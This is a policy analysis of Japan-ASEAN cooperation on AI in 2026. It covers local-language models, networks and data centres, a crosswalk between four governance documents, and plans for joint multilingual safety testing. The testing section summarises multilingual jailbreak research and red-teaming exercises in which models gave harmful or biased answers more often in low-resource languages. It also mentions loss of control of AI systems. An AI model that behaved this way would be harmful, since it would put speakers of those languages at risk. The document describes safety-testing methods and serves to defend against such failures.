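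### The October 2026 session and the turn towards robots

In early October 2026 the Japanese government held an online session on the Co-Creation Initiative as part of the ASEAN AI Summit, according to *Nhật Bản chủ động thúc đẩy hợp tác AI với ASEAN* (2026), a report by Viet Nam's state radio, VOV. A headline in 日本時事新聞 said Japan had explained its progress and promoted "vertical AI", for single industries, and "physical AI", for robots and machines. Neither MIC nor the Foreign Ministry appears to have published a detailed account, so it is unclear what progress officials reported or whether they discussed the Khmer model.

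A headline is weak evidence of a policy change, but this one fits what Japan was doing at home. In July the government announced plans for 10 million AI-equipped robots in more than a dozen sectors by 2040, CNA reported. *"AI 뒤처졌다" 인정한 일본…소버린 AI 투자 규모 세계 2위* (김, 2026) reports that by October Japan was acknowledging that it had fallen behind in AI and was relying on its strengths in manufacturing and robotics to catch up. MIC also drew up the Work Plan 2026 with Japanese companies' expansion abroad in mind, according to its *第5回日ASEANデジタル大臣会合* (2026).

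Vertical AI could still involve local languages. A system for Cambodian nurses would have to understand Khmer medical terms, including the abbreviations nurses write. But a company could probably build it from a general model and a hospital's own documents. The system would then belong to the company or the hospital, and Cambodia would not gain a Khmer model or a public collection of Khmer text.

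Physical AI depends much less on language. Developers train it on camera images, sensor readings and recordings of movement, so a robot arm in a Thai car factory needs very little Thai-language data. If Japan's engineers and budgets went mainly into this work, the promise of local-language models could go unfulfilled without anyone withdrawing it. The Joint Statement would not prevent that, because it sets no minimum amount of work on these models.

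The change may matter less than it seems. Japan may have been reporting on the Initiative's four pillars in order, since applied AI was always the first and local-language models were half of the fourth. Applications may also do more for many users, because the best general models already answer questions in Khmer fairly well, and a rural clinic would probably prefer a working diagnostic tool to another chatbot.

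Speakers of languages that general models still handle badly have the most to lose, and they are also the least attractive customers for a company selling industrial AI. In their April brief, Isono and Kumagai recommend that Japan lead on institutions, safety and cultural fit instead of competing over base models. A programme that followed their advice would pay for local text and tests, which are of little use to a company that sells robots.

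Japan was still pursuing the Initiative in November, when Takaichi reported on it at the Manila summit. The day before the summit, VOV's *Nhật Bản đề xuất Sáng kiến “Cầu nối châu Á” với ASEAN* (2026) reported that she was expected to propose an "Asia Bridge" initiative on advanced technology. The account of her remarks in 日本時事新聞 does not mention an initiative by that name, so she may have proposed it elsewhere or under another title.

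### 5G trials, cables and the digital corridor

The ministers in Hanoi promised to "promote cooperation" on data centres and networks for AI. Japan's most developed infrastructure work in the region is on mobile networks. A mobile operator traditionally buys all the equipment for its base stations from a single supplier, because one company's parts do not work with another's. Open RAN sets common standards for the connections between parts, so that operators can combine equipment from different suppliers. Japan promotes it partly for security and partly to help Japanese suppliers enter a market that a few large companies dominate.

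The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications lists studies and trials in five ASEAN countries. The years are Japanese financial years, which begin in April.

| Country | Feasibility study | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Thailand | – | 2021, 2022 |
| Philippines | 2022 | 2023, 2024, 2025 |
| Viet Nam | 2022 | – |
| Indonesia | 2023 | – |
| Cambodia | – | 2024 |

Indonesia has gone furthest. According to MIC, a Japanese company and a local one signed a commercial contract in 2025 for a service that uses Open RAN to provide broadband by 5G radio instead of cable. Moving from a memorandum to a contract took about two years, which is a useful benchmark for the Khmer model. The Philippines has had three years of trials, and MIC reports no comparable contract there.

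All of this work predates the Joint Statement, and it doesn't supply any computing power for training AI models. A 5G network carries a user's question to a model and brings back the answer. Some companies, including Japan's SoftBank, want to install AI chips in base stations and use the chips' spare capacity to run models. These chips would be poorly suited to training because they would be spread across many sites, and training requires chips to exchange large amounts of data constantly.

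Undersea cables have the same limitation. JICT, an investment fund that MIC oversees, has approved up to 78 million dollars for a roughly 400-million-dollar cable project centred on Southeast Asia. Better cables would help a Cambodian ministry use a model in Singapore or Tokyo, but they wouldn't reduce its dependence on whoever owns the computers there.

The "FOIP Digital Corridor" that Takaichi mentioned in Manila may turn out to be more of the same kind of work. The report in 日本時事新聞 gives the corridor's name but no route, budget or list of projects. The name suggests cables and networks, and perhaps data centres, but that is a guess.

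### Data centres and computing power

Data centres are the part of the pledge most relevant to AI, but also where Japan's government has made the least visible progress in ASEAN. The data centre projects in MIC's white paper are in India and Uzbekistan. JICT approved up to 86 million dollars for the Indian one in 2022 and up to 91.2 million more in 2024, over twice its maximum for the Southeast Asian cable. Private Japanese companies also operate in the region. NTT, for example, has data centres in several ASEAN countries, but these are ordinary business and did not require the Joint Statement.

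Musa Adnin, a delegate from Brunei, told the Japan-ASEAN business forum in Bangkok in July 2026 that no Japanese company had taken part in his country's recent tenders for data centres. He praised Japanese technology but thought that Western and Chinese competitors were quicker to carry out projects, according to LiveNews.co.nz. One small country's experience does not prove a regional pattern, but it suggests that something other than a shortage of demand is holding Japanese companies back.

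Cambodia may get a national data centre with Japanese help. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs includes the centre in its aid plan for Cambodia and offers grants for construction and equipment. The centre's stated purpose is digital government. It could later run a Khmer language model for ministries that want to keep citizens' data in the country, if someone paid for suitable chips, electricity and maintenance staff.

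Training the model would take little computing power. OpenSeal and the larger Sea-Lion v4.8 each needed less than eight days on 32 chips or fewer. A team could rent that capacity abroad and download the finished weights. Building a base model from scratch would take far more. OpenSeal's base model had already been trained on at least 115 times as many tokens as the researchers added. At OpenSeal's speed and price, training on that many tokens would occupy 32 chips for about seven months and cost around 1.4 million dollars, not counting failed attempts.

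Japan could supply the computing for a Khmer model without building anything in Southeast Asia, either by paying for rented chips or by giving Cambodian researchers time on machines in Japan. Kishida's July 2024 plan included graphics processors for Southeast Asian developers. The Work Plan 2026 includes 5G radios, cybersecurity exercises and research forums, but no chips or computing time.

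## Which AI rules and laws would the cooperation shape?

Japan and ASEAN promised to compare four voluntary documents, two that Japan promotes and two that ASEAN wrote. The comparison could spare companies some duplicated paperwork, and governments could borrow from the documents when they write laws. But Japan regulates AI mainly through guidance, so a government that wants compulsory checks and fines will find more to copy in European Union law.

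### The four documents

The first is the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which the group's leaders endorsed in October 2023. It lists eleven actions for developers of the most advanced systems, including looking for risks before and after release, publishing what a system can and cannot do, sharing information about incidents, protecting model weights from theft, and helping people recognise AI-generated content. Companies, universities and public bodies can endorse the code.

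Few organisations in Southeast Asia build systems of that kind. Most companies there buy or adapt a model, and the G7 did not say how much adaptation makes someone a developer of "advanced" AI. The G7 countries partly filled this gap in December 2023 with twelve principles that everyone who works with AI should apply "when and as relevant and appropriate".

Japan's own guidance is more useful to ordinary companies. *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026), from MIC and the economy ministry (METI), defines three roles for companies. A developer trains or adjusts a model, a provider builds it into a product or service, and a business user works with that product or service. A company can have more than one role. For example, a Cambodian start-up that fine-tuned a Google model and sold it as a chatbot would be both developer and provider.

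Developers, providers and business users share ten principles, including safety, fairness, privacy and transparency, and each has further tasks. Developers, for instance, should keep records of how they built a system, and business users should use it as the provider intended. The guidelines do not cover consumers, or people and companies that only supply data.

The two ministries say they chose guidance over rules because law tends to lag behind the technology and detailed obligations might discourage innovation. They also expect some pressure to come from the market, and warn companies that they may lose business if society finds their efforts inadequate.

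ASEAN's original Guide, ASEAN (2024), is for organisations that use "traditional" AI, meaning systems that classify, predict or recommend but do not produce new content. It covers internal oversight, how far people should be involved in decisions, running the system, and communicating with those it affects. It illustrates the advice with cases from the region, including the Indonesian ride-hailing company Gojek and Singapore's education ministry.

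The 2025 expansion on generative AI, ASEAN (2025), instead addresses its recommendations to regional policymakers and expressly leaves out advice to national ones. It lists things "for ASEAN to explore" in nine areas, from data to incident reporting. Examples include a shared collection of text in the region's languages and a common definition of an AI incident.

| Document | Latest version | Main audience |
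|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima Code of Conduct | October 2023 | Developers of the most advanced AI |
| Japan's AI Guidelines for Business | March 2026 | Companies and public bodies that develop, provide or use AI |
| ASEAN Guide | February 2024 | Organisations that develop or use traditional AI |
| Expanded ASEAN Guide | January 2025 | ASEAN policymakers |

G7 and ASEAN guidance is harder to compare because it addresses different audiences. Where the G7 asks developers to take an action, ASEAN's Expanded Guide often suggests that governments hold a forum on the subject.

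### Taking one duty through all four

Such a comparison, often called a mapping or crosswalk, usually has three steps. Officials first break each document into individual duties and note who should do what, and when. They then compare the duties across the documents and mark each as a full match, a partial match or a gap. Finally, they list the evidence that would satisfy both documents, such as a single test report.

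Japan's AI Safety Institute has already prepared a crosswalk between the country's AI guidelines for business and the risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency.

Only the third step saves companies money. The ministers in Hanoi promised interoperability in general terms, but the specific task they set covers only the first two steps. A table of matching paragraphs would help a company's lawyers find the corresponding passages, but it would not oblige anyone in Jakarta to accept a report written for Tokyo.

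Labelling AI-generated content is a good test case because all four documents touch on it. Suppose a Japanese company develops an image generator and a Thai advertising agency uses it to make a picture of a beach festival that never took place.

Under the Hiroshima code, the developer should mark the picture if that is technically feasible. One method is a watermark, a signal in the image that software can detect. The marking should identify the model or service that made the picture but need not identify the user. The G7 also wants developers to work on tools that let people check whether a picture came from the developer's system. The code has no separate instruction for the agency.

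Japan's guidelines reproduce the code for developers in full. They also apply to the agency, because under them every company in the chain should, within reason, tell the people concerned that it is using AI and for what purpose. The ministries suggest watermarks as one way to prevent misunderstandings but do not require them.

Under the original ASEAN Guide, organisations that deploy AI have "a responsibility to clearly disclose" that they are doing so. ASEAN's example is an online shop that tells customers it uses their purchase history to recommend products. This duty to disclose the use of a system does not obviously extend to a single AI-generated picture. ASEAN left how to tell real content from generated content to its later work on generative AI.

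The later Expanded Guide has a section on the subject, but the section contains no instructions for either company. The guide recommends that ASEAN help governments and businesses share good practice and collect real examples. It does not specify what information a label should contain.

| Document | Who should act on the festival picture | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code | The developer | Mark it where feasible, identify the model, work on a checking tool |
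| Japan's guidelines | The developer and the agency | The same for the developer; reasonable disclosure by both |
| ASEAN Guide | The agency | Disclose that it uses an AI system |
| Expanded ASEAN Guide | ASEAN and its members | Share methods, align with global norms, add policies and enforcement |

An official would probably record a partial match between the code and the Expanded Guide, because they share an aim but assign it to different actors. On labelling, ASEAN's voluntary guide is closer to a law than the G7 code that Japan wants it to match, because the guide addresses enforcement and the code's action on labelling does not. The guide warns that people can alter watermarks and strip identifying data from files, and concludes that governments need "policies and enforcement measures" alongside the technology.

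Other duties match less well. The G7 asks developers to protect model weights and guard against theft by insiders, whereas ASEAN's section on security covers flaws, attacks and secure design without mentioning weights. Under the G7 code, developers should also test whether a system could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, a danger ASEAN discusses among risks "for future consideration". The difference is reasonable, because a region that mostly imports its base models cannot easily test them before release. It would be a problem only if a Southeast Asian company began to build such systems.

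Democracy may be the most awkward subject. In its code, the G7 wants organisations to respect democracy and not to develop AI in ways that undermine "democratic values", and Japan's guidelines also include it. Democracy is not among the ASEAN Guide's seven principles, which are transparency, fairness, security and safety, human-centricity, privacy, accountability, and robustness. ASEAN's members include one-party states and an absolute monarchy, so officials would probably rather match the code's passages on testing and security than draw attention to the one on democracy.

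Any mapping will also need regular updates. Japan published the current version of its guidelines nearly eleven weeks after the Hanoi meeting. One of the main changes, according to a summary by the lawyer Yuka Minoda in the Oh-Ebashi Newsletter (2026), was new material on physical AI and on AI agents, which act on their own to reach a goal. Under the guidelines, companies should build in points where a person decides and give an agent only the access it needs. The Expanded ASEAN Guide, from January 2025, treats agents that work without human oversight as a longer-term concern. A comparison made when the ministers met would have missed this difference.

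It is unclear whether officials have finished the comparison, which the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications scheduled for 2026. The ministers' Joint Statement covers all four documents, two from each side, but the ministry's plan mentions only the Hiroshima code and the "ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics". That title may be shorthand for both ASEAN guides, or officials may have decided to start with one pair.

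### The Friends Group

The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group is Japan's main way of spreading the code beyond the G7. Japan launched it in May 2024 at a ministerial meeting of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The group had 60 member countries and regions at the end of 2025, nine of them in ASEAN.

Countries that join signal support for the process, but they do not have to pass a law or make their companies follow the code. This helps explain how governments with such different political systems could all join. It also makes membership limited evidence that a country will do either.

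The group had grown to 66 countries and regions by the time it met in Tokyo on 15 and 16 March 2026. A parallel "Partners Community" had 38 member companies and organisations, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026). Chea Vandeth, who had signed the agreement on a Khmer model in January, gave a keynote on Cambodia's experience with AI, according to Cambodia's Ministry of Post and Telecommunications.

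The members left with an action plan for the following year. In the text that Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) published, they undertake the work "on a voluntary basis". The ministry's *「広島AIプロセス・フレンズグループ アクションプラン2026」の概要* describes at least three items that directly involve ASEAN members. Thailand's foreign ministry is to take part in a workshop with the OECD and Japan on the OECD's AI principles and the Hiroshima reporting system. Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, is to help share knowledge about AI governance and transparency through seminars and websites, together with companies such as Google and Fujitsu. IMDA is also to study with Japan how the Hiroshima reporting system fits with countries' own frameworks. The third participant is a school, Fayston Preparatory School, which suggests that the study will be exploratory rather than a negotiation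 between regulators.

The study may still be more useful than the mapping promised in Hanoi, because the reporting system collects evidence of how developers follow the code. Since February 2025, developers have been able to answer a common set of questions, and the OECD publishes their answers. If Singapore accepted part of a developer's report under one of its own frameworks, the company would have significantly less work to do.

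So far the reporting system has attracted more governments than companies. The Friends Group has 66 members, but according to MIC and METI, only 25 organisations had submitted reports by March 2026, nine of them Japanese. Participants told MIC that reporting improved coordination between their teams and let them compare themselves with international standards. These benefits to companies don't show that their AI systems became safer. A new version of the questions, released in 2026, is meant to be easier for smaller firms, which could help in Southeast Asia.

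Japan and Viet Nam have also used the group for bilateral work. Their ministers met in Tokyo on 2 October 2026, and the workshop in Quang Ninh was on 30 October, according to Báo Chính phủ's *Việt Nam* (2026), a report in the Vietnamese government's online newspaper. Yukio Teramura of MIC described Japan's approach to governance, safety and risk.

The Vietnamese speakers were more interested in building AI. Tuoi Tre News reported that the technology company FPT discussed how to turn governance frameworks into systems that businesses can run, and the state-linked VNPT AI described its infrastructure. The Ministry of Justice presented plans for national data infrastructure and for trustworthy legal AI, which seems to mean AI for legal work rather than a law about AI. Nguyen Thi Ngoc Trang, who heads the national digital institute, said technological self-reliance had to go together with international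 cooperation. A meeting like this gives Japanese officials a chance to influence Vietnamese rules, but it is not evidence that they changed any.

### What "risk-based" means for a loan

Japan's AI law, the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of AI-related Technology, took full effect in September 2025. It mainly encourages AI and leaves most AI-specific duties to guidance. On 19 December 2025 the government's AI headquarters used Article 13 of the act to issue a guideline on the proper development and use of AI, which also encourages voluntary efforts. Companies in Japan must still obey older laws on personal data, copyright and particular industries when they develop or use AI.

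Like stricter systems, the Japanese and ASEAN documents are "risk-based", meaning they call for more precautions where harm is more serious or more likely. The most important details are who assesses the risk and what happens if they get it wrong.

A bank might use AI to predict whether people will repay a loan and turn down applicants with low scores. If 50,000 people apply in a year and the system wrongly rejects 2% of them, 1,000 people are denied a loan they could have repaid. Some might have used it to start a business or pay for medical treatment. A film recommendation service could be wrong ten times as often and hardly harm anyone.

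Under Japan's approach, the bank considers the system's purpose, the people it affects, and how severe and likely the harm is, then assigns a risk level such as high, medium or low. Credit scoring should be rated high. In fields where AI profiling can seriously affect people's rights, the Japanese ministries ask for the greatest possible accuracy and an understanding of the predictions' limits. Staff should also be able to intervene, and the bank should make sure they don't automatically approve the system's recommendations.

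ASEAN mentions credit scoring as an example of AI that could worsen discrimination. Under its Guide, a bank would assess the risk and then choose one of three levels of human involvement. With a "human in the loop", the system only advises and a person decides. With a "human over the loop", a person supervises and can intervene. With a "human out of the loop", the system decides alone. Because refusals do the most damage, a cautious bank might let the system approve small loans under supervision but have staff decide every refusal. The bank should also test regularly for bias and be able to tell applicants which factors most affected the decision.

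The bank makes the important choices in both cases. If it called its system low-risk to save money, neither document would set a penalty, though it might still break a banking or privacy law.

European lawmakers decided themselves which AI systems count as high-risk. Annex III of the EU AI Act, which is binding, lists systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those for detecting fraud. A bank in the EU therefore can't avoid the duties for high-risk systems by giving its own system a lower risk rating.

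In the March 2026 version of Japan's guidelines, the two ministries recommend that same list, Annex III, as reference material for companies that need help classifying risks, as the Oh-Ebashi Newsletter notes. An ASEAN official who followed the Japanese guidance closely would therefore also be consulting European law.

The new version also moves discriminatory output from the technical risks to the ethical and legal ones, on the reasoning that technical features alone cannot determine whether a result is a problem. This matters for lending in Southeast Asia. A test can show that a system rejects loan applicants from one ethnic group more often than another, but each country has to decide which differences its law will allow, and no mapping between documents can settle that.

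### Is the light approach what ASEAN needs?

Supporters of guidance have a good argument about cost. A compulsory system needs inspectors, technical experts and courts that understand the evidence, and smaller ASEAN governments would struggle to provide them. Companies would have to pay for audits and lawyers, which is easier for Google than for a start-up in Vientiane. In the National Law Review, lawyers at Squire Patton Boggs say they think ASEAN's use of guidance strikes "a healthy balance" in a diverse region where many markets are still at an early digital stage.

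Guidance is also easier to revise than legislation, which a parliament might need about two years to amend. Japan first issued its business guidelines in April 2024 and had expanded them to cover AI agents and robots by March 2026.

Singapore shows that voluntary AI guidance can be thorough. ASEAN's own Guide cites Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework as an example. In October 2024 Singapore's cybersecurity agency issued guidelines on securing AI systems, with a longer companion guide that it describes as not prescriptive. But Singapore has well-staffed regulators and companies that want to stay on good terms with them. The same guidance might have little effect in a country without either. Singapore's neighbours can also already turn to it for practical guidance, which leaves Japan less room to shape their rules.

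Voluntary rules work best on companies that were already careful, which is their main weakness. Criminals who make fake videos for fraud will ignore the G7's recommendation to add watermarks. Even honest companies may cut back on testing when a competitor releases its product first. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* concluded that the Guide's effect would depend on how closely member states referred to it in their national strategies.

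Some governments will want enforceable duties, and Japan's material is only a partial model for them. The table lists what someone drafting a law would need, again using labelling as the example.

| Part of a labelling law | What the drafter could take from the code or Japan's guidelines |
|---|---|
| Definitions | Developer, provider, business user, generative AI, AI agent |
| The duty itself | Mark the content, identify the model, work on a checking tool |
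| Evidence | Logs, technical documents and public reports |
| Exceptions | Only general limits, such as "where technically feasible" |
| A regulator with powers to inspect | Nothing specific |
| Penalties | None |

The upper half of the table is useful because defining who counts as a developer is difficult, and Japan has revised its definition with companies' help. The wording would still need work, because Japan's guidelines repeatedly ask for measures "to the extent" that they are reasonable or technically possible. This is sensible advice for companies, but a judge could not fine anyone under it without a clearer standard.

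A government can use the Japanese material and still make binding rules. It could take its definitions and record-keeping from Japan and its list of high-risk uses and its penalties from Europe. The G7 introduced its Hiroshima code as something for organisations to follow "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". Companies might object that they already follow the code and need no further rules, but a government could point to that introduction in reply.

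The clearest evidence of Japanese influence is in ASEAN's guidance and predates the Hanoi meeting. The Expanded Guide proposes a voluntary framework for dividing responsibility between developers, cloud companies and users, and suggests aligning it with international practice, such as the Hiroshima code. Japan can count this as a success, although ASEAN refers much more often to the standards bodies ISO and NIST and to the OECD.

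National law is harder for Japan to influence, because each government drafts its own and can take advice from anyone. ASEAN's original Guide tells developers to check the legal requirements of every country where they plan to use a system. Developers will still have to do this after any mapping, because following a voluntary code does not exempt them from a statute with different requirements.

### The Digital Economy Framework Agreement

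ASEAN's new digital treaty could eventually matter more than the four guides because it is binding. ASEAN and Japan promised in Hanoi to promote it. ASEAN governments signed it in November 2026, and it should take effect in mid-May 2027.

The treaty covers AI among other subjects. Treaties of this kind bind governments, so a company would normally notice this one only when its own country changed a law or procedure. The treaty's rules on data may affect AI developers sooner than its rules on AI. For example, a team that wants to combine Thai, Lao and Khmer text has to know whether it may move the personal data in that text across borders.

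Japan is not a member of ASEAN, so it is not bound by the treaty. It can offer training and share its experience of moving data safely between countries, but ASEAN's members will decide among themselves what the treaty requires. If they later want common AI rules that companies must follow, they could build on the treaty without Japan's consent. The mapping would then be useful mainly to Japanese companies, which would need to know how far their existing paperwork met the new requirements.

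## How would Japan and ASEAN test the safety of AI systems together?

To learn how a model behaves, testers have to ask it questions in languages such as Thai or Khmer and judge the answers, because matching the paragraphs of four documents doesn't show this. Institutes in Japan and Singapore do this kind of testing, and in early 2025 they led a joint test in ten languages. Malay was the only one native to Southeast Asia. A similar test in more of the region's languages is probably the most useful thing the Hanoi agreement could produce.

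### Who would do the work

In the Joint Statement, ASEAN and Japan named two ASEAN bodies and two programmes for cooperation on safety. The older body is the Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI). ASEAN's 2024 guide recommended creating such a group to drive and oversee the region's work on AI governance. The group's officials can agree on which harms matter and write that into regional guidance, but they would need engineers and linguists from elsewhere to run a test.

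The ASEAN AI Safety Network is newer. Malaysia pushed for it while chairing ASEAN in 2025, and the bloc's leaders backed it at their Kuala Lumpur summit that October. Such a network lets national bodies share methods, findings and experts, so its strength depends on what each government contributes. Neither the network nor the WG-AI can order a company to hand over a model, because ASEAN itself lacks that power.

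The network's Partnership Programme would train people who might later test AI. Only one of the four, the ASEAN Programme on AI Governance and Safety Testing, has testing in its name.

Japan's AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which answers to the economy ministry (METI). Several other ministries take part, including MIC. In September 2024 the institute published a guide to evaluating AI from ten perspectives, including harmful output, misinformation, fairness, privacy and security. A companion guide covers red teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave so that its developers can fix it. The institute is not a regulator, and companies cooperate with it voluntarily.

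In May 2024, Singapore gave the same role to the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. The centre works with the regulator IMDA, which offers free software for testing language models.

| Body | What it could bring to a joint test | What it would need from others |
|---|---|---|
| WG-AI | Agreement among governments on what to test | Technical staff |
| ASEAN AI Safety Network | Contacts, shared methods, wider use of the results | People and money from member states |
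| Japan's AI Safety Institute | Published methods, experience of joint tests | Speakers of Southeast Asian languages |
| Singapore's institute | The same, plus regional contacts | Speakers of Khmer, Lao and Burmese |

The two institutes could do most of the technical work. The ASEAN bodies matter because a test run by Japan and Singapore alone would carry little weight with the governments of Indonesia or Cambodia, since they would have had no say in what counted as harmful.

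### How to make a shared test

Suppose Japan, Thailand and Cambodia want to know whether a chatbot will help someone commit online fraud, a crime that troubles all three countries.

Japan and ASEAN first have to agree on which harms to test for. Fraud is an easy choice because every government opposes it, but political speech is much harder. Thailand punishes insults to the monarchy with prison and Japan has no such law, so an AI's answer could be illegal in one country and acceptable in the other. If each government counted obedience to its own speech laws as "safety", nobody could compare the results, and a government could use a safety test to demand censorship. It would make sense to test for harms that all the countries recognise and score any national additions separately.

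Native speakers then write the prompts. Translating an English set is quicker and makes languages easier to compare, but the translators have to replace American details, such as a Social Security number, with local ones. Some prompts should be written in the local language from the start, since criminals in Cambodia do not necessarily use the same stories as criminals in the United States.

The set also needs harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. For example, the model should help if a tester asks for a poster warning pensioners about fake bank messages.

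Next, the testers ask the model each question several times with the same settings. They also record the exact version and date, because companies update their models often.

Someone then has to grade the answers. People who speak the language are the best judges, but they are slow, so testers often use a second AI model and have people check a sample. A grading model that is weak in one language can distort the comparison. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers in English and 1,000 in Khmer, and 100 in each set are unacceptable. If the grading model catches 90 of the unacceptable answers in English but only 50 in Khmer, the measured failure rates will be 9% and 5%, and the chatbot will look safer in Khmer even though it is equally unsafe in both languages.

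Human graders disagree too, so at least two of them should judge the same answers. Testers commonly measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two graders judge 200 answers. Both accept 150, both reject 20, and each rejects 15 that the other accepts. They agree on 170 of 200, or 85%. But each grader accepts 82.5% of the answers, and two people accepting at random at that rate would agree about 71% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is therefore only about 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement. The organisers would do better to rewrite the grading instructions than to publish the score.

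The number of prompts also matters. If a model gave 10 unacceptable answers to 100 English prompts and 14 to 100 Thai ones, the difference could easily be chance. At those rates, testers would need about 500 prompts in each language for the gap to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The organisers should publish separate results for each language and each kind of harm. A model that behaved acceptably 99% of the time in nine languages but 70% of the time in Khmer would average just over 96%. That average would hide the problem from Khmer speakers.

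### Why an English score does not carry over

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests using examples that are mostly in English. The models apply some of this training to other languages, but not reliably. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023), Yue Deng and colleagues at Alibaba tested two OpenAI models in nine languages besides English. The models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in languages with little training text, such as Javanese, as in those with plenty, such as Vietnamese. Newer models understand the region's languages much better, so the gap has probably narrowed, but measuring it would require new tests in each language.

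Poor understanding can also make a model look safe. A model that answers a harmful question in Lao with nonsense does no damage, but its next version may write better Lao and give a usable answer. Testers should therefore record whether the model understood the question as well as whether its answer was acceptable.

English tests miss some harms. For example, a test built around American racial stereotypes can't show whether a model insults Cambodia's ethnic Vietnamese minority. Developers' existing language and culture benchmarks aren't enough to detect this either, because a model that can accurately describe a country's stereotypes may still repeat them.

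### Two tests that have already taken place

In late 2024 IMDA and Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit, ran a red-teaming exercise on cultural bias. They brought 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics and sociology to Singapore from nine Asian countries, including Japan, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Viet Nam. More than 300 other people took part online. Working in English and their own languages, the participants tried to draw biased answers from four models: Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama, Cohere's Aya and AI Singapore's Sea-Lion.

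Gender was the most common subject of bias, and more than two thirds of the successful attempts were in languages other than English. That share depends partly on how often participants tried each language, and they chose their own questions, so it does not mean that the models were twice as biased in Thai or Korean. Exercises like this are good at finding unexpected kinds of failure, but a standard set of prompts gives a fairer comparison.

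Japan and Singapore used such a set in early 2025, when they led a test with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. All belonged to an international network of AI safety institutes, which has since become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Singapore was the network's only founding member from ASEAN.

The partners tested two open-weight models in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Both people and an AI model graded the answers.

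The partners' report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, found that the safeguards were more effective in some languages and against some kinds of harm than others. The AI grader's reliability also varied. The partners concluded that future tests needed translations adapted to each culture, clearer instructions for human graders and more thorough testing of the instructions for AI graders.

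If spread evenly, 6,000 prompts would come to about 600 per language and 120 for each kind of harm in each language. With 120 prompts, a measured failure rate of 10% has a margin of error of more than five percentage points. The test could therefore reveal large weaknesses but could not reliably rank languages with similar failure rates. Because both models are old, the procedure is now more useful than the scores.

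In another exercise that year, the network tested AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led the part on cybersecurity. Japan took part again, so it and Singapore already had a working method for joint tests when the ministers met in Hanoi. A Khmer or Thai version of the tests would need prompts, graders and some money, but no new scientific research.

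### The partnership launched in Manila

At the ASEAN-Japan summit on 17 November 2026, Takaichi announced a Japan-ASEAN AI Safety and Security Partnership. *Jepang dan ASEAN Luncurkan Kemitraan Keamanan AI* (Ariesta, 2026) quotes her, in Indonesian translation, as saying that it responded to new vulnerabilities created by AI's rapid development and that Japan wanted to explore solutions with ASEAN.

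The idea for a safety partnership seems to have developed late. When the foreign ministers met in July, Motegi described AI cooperation only as part of the economic partnership, and the record published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan does not mention a safety partnership. In Manila, Takaichi discussed AI in two places. According to 日本時事新聞, which translated an English summary from the prime minister's office, she reported on the Co-Creation Initiative under the economic pillar, as Motegi had. She raised the new partnership in her opening remarks, right after supply chains and arbitrary export controls. Japan was therefore presenting AI risk to heads of government as a question of regional resilience, whereas in Hanoi it had been one of several subjects for digital ministers.

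It is harder to tell whether "security" here mainly means protection from cyberattacks. "Vulnerability" is the usual word for a software flaw that attackers can exploit, and Takaichi also condemned North Korea's malicious cyber activity at the summit. But Japan and ASEAN did not need a new partnership to discuss cyberattacks. Their officials already met every year on cybersecurity policy, and had held their nineteenth meeting in Bangkok less than three weeks earlier, on 27 and 28 October. They reviewed eight areas of cooperation, including joint exercises and the protection of critical infrastructure, and agreed to involve companies more, according to 日本時事新聞's *日ASEANサイバー政策会議、バンコクで19回目 演習など8分野の協力継続* (2026).

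Other Japanese texts suggest a broader meaning. In its outline of the Co-Creation Initiative, Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote of "AI security (including cybersecurity)", which implies that the term covers more than cybersecurity. Eight days before Manila, Takaichi had named cyberattacks and loss of control as security problems. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system.

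Fraud may also belong on the list. In the July record, the Foreign Ministry gave organised fraud as an example of cooperation in "safety and security fields", and Ariesta reported that Marcos mentioned online scams when speaking in Manila. Cyberattacks are probably the most urgent concern, followed closely by fraud. Loss of control would be the most unusual subject for ASEAN, whose guidance treats AI agents without human oversight as a longer-term matter.

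The partnership's name does little to clarify whether it covers safety as well as security. 日本時事新聞's own Japanese translation uses the term for national security and has no separate word for safety, while Ariesta's Indonesian version has words for both.

None of the press accounts, including one by EconoTimes that draws on the Foreign Ministry, specifies an agency in charge, a budget, a first project or a link to the WG-AI and the AI Safety Network. The partners might test models together, warn each other of attacks or help ministries repair their software. Each task would need different people. Testing would suit the AI safety institutes, while warnings about attacks would suit the cybersecurity agencies that met in Bangkok.

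ASEAN leaders' enthusiasm is also hard to judge. They praised six Japanese programmes by name, but not the new partnership, according to 日本時事新聞. The partnership had launched only that day, so it had no results to praise yet.

Singapore is well placed to start practical work under the partnership, because it currently coordinates ASEAN's relations with Japan and its AI safety institute has already run multilingual tests with Japan's. If the partners want an early result, extending those tests to Thai, Khmer and Vietnamese would be easier than starting a new programme.

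### Japan and the Paris Call

Takaichi made her remark about loss of control on 9 November, at a meeting on AI security that the French government hosted. She joined online, called international cooperation essential and said Japan aimed to host an AI summit soon, according to Jiji Press's *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026).

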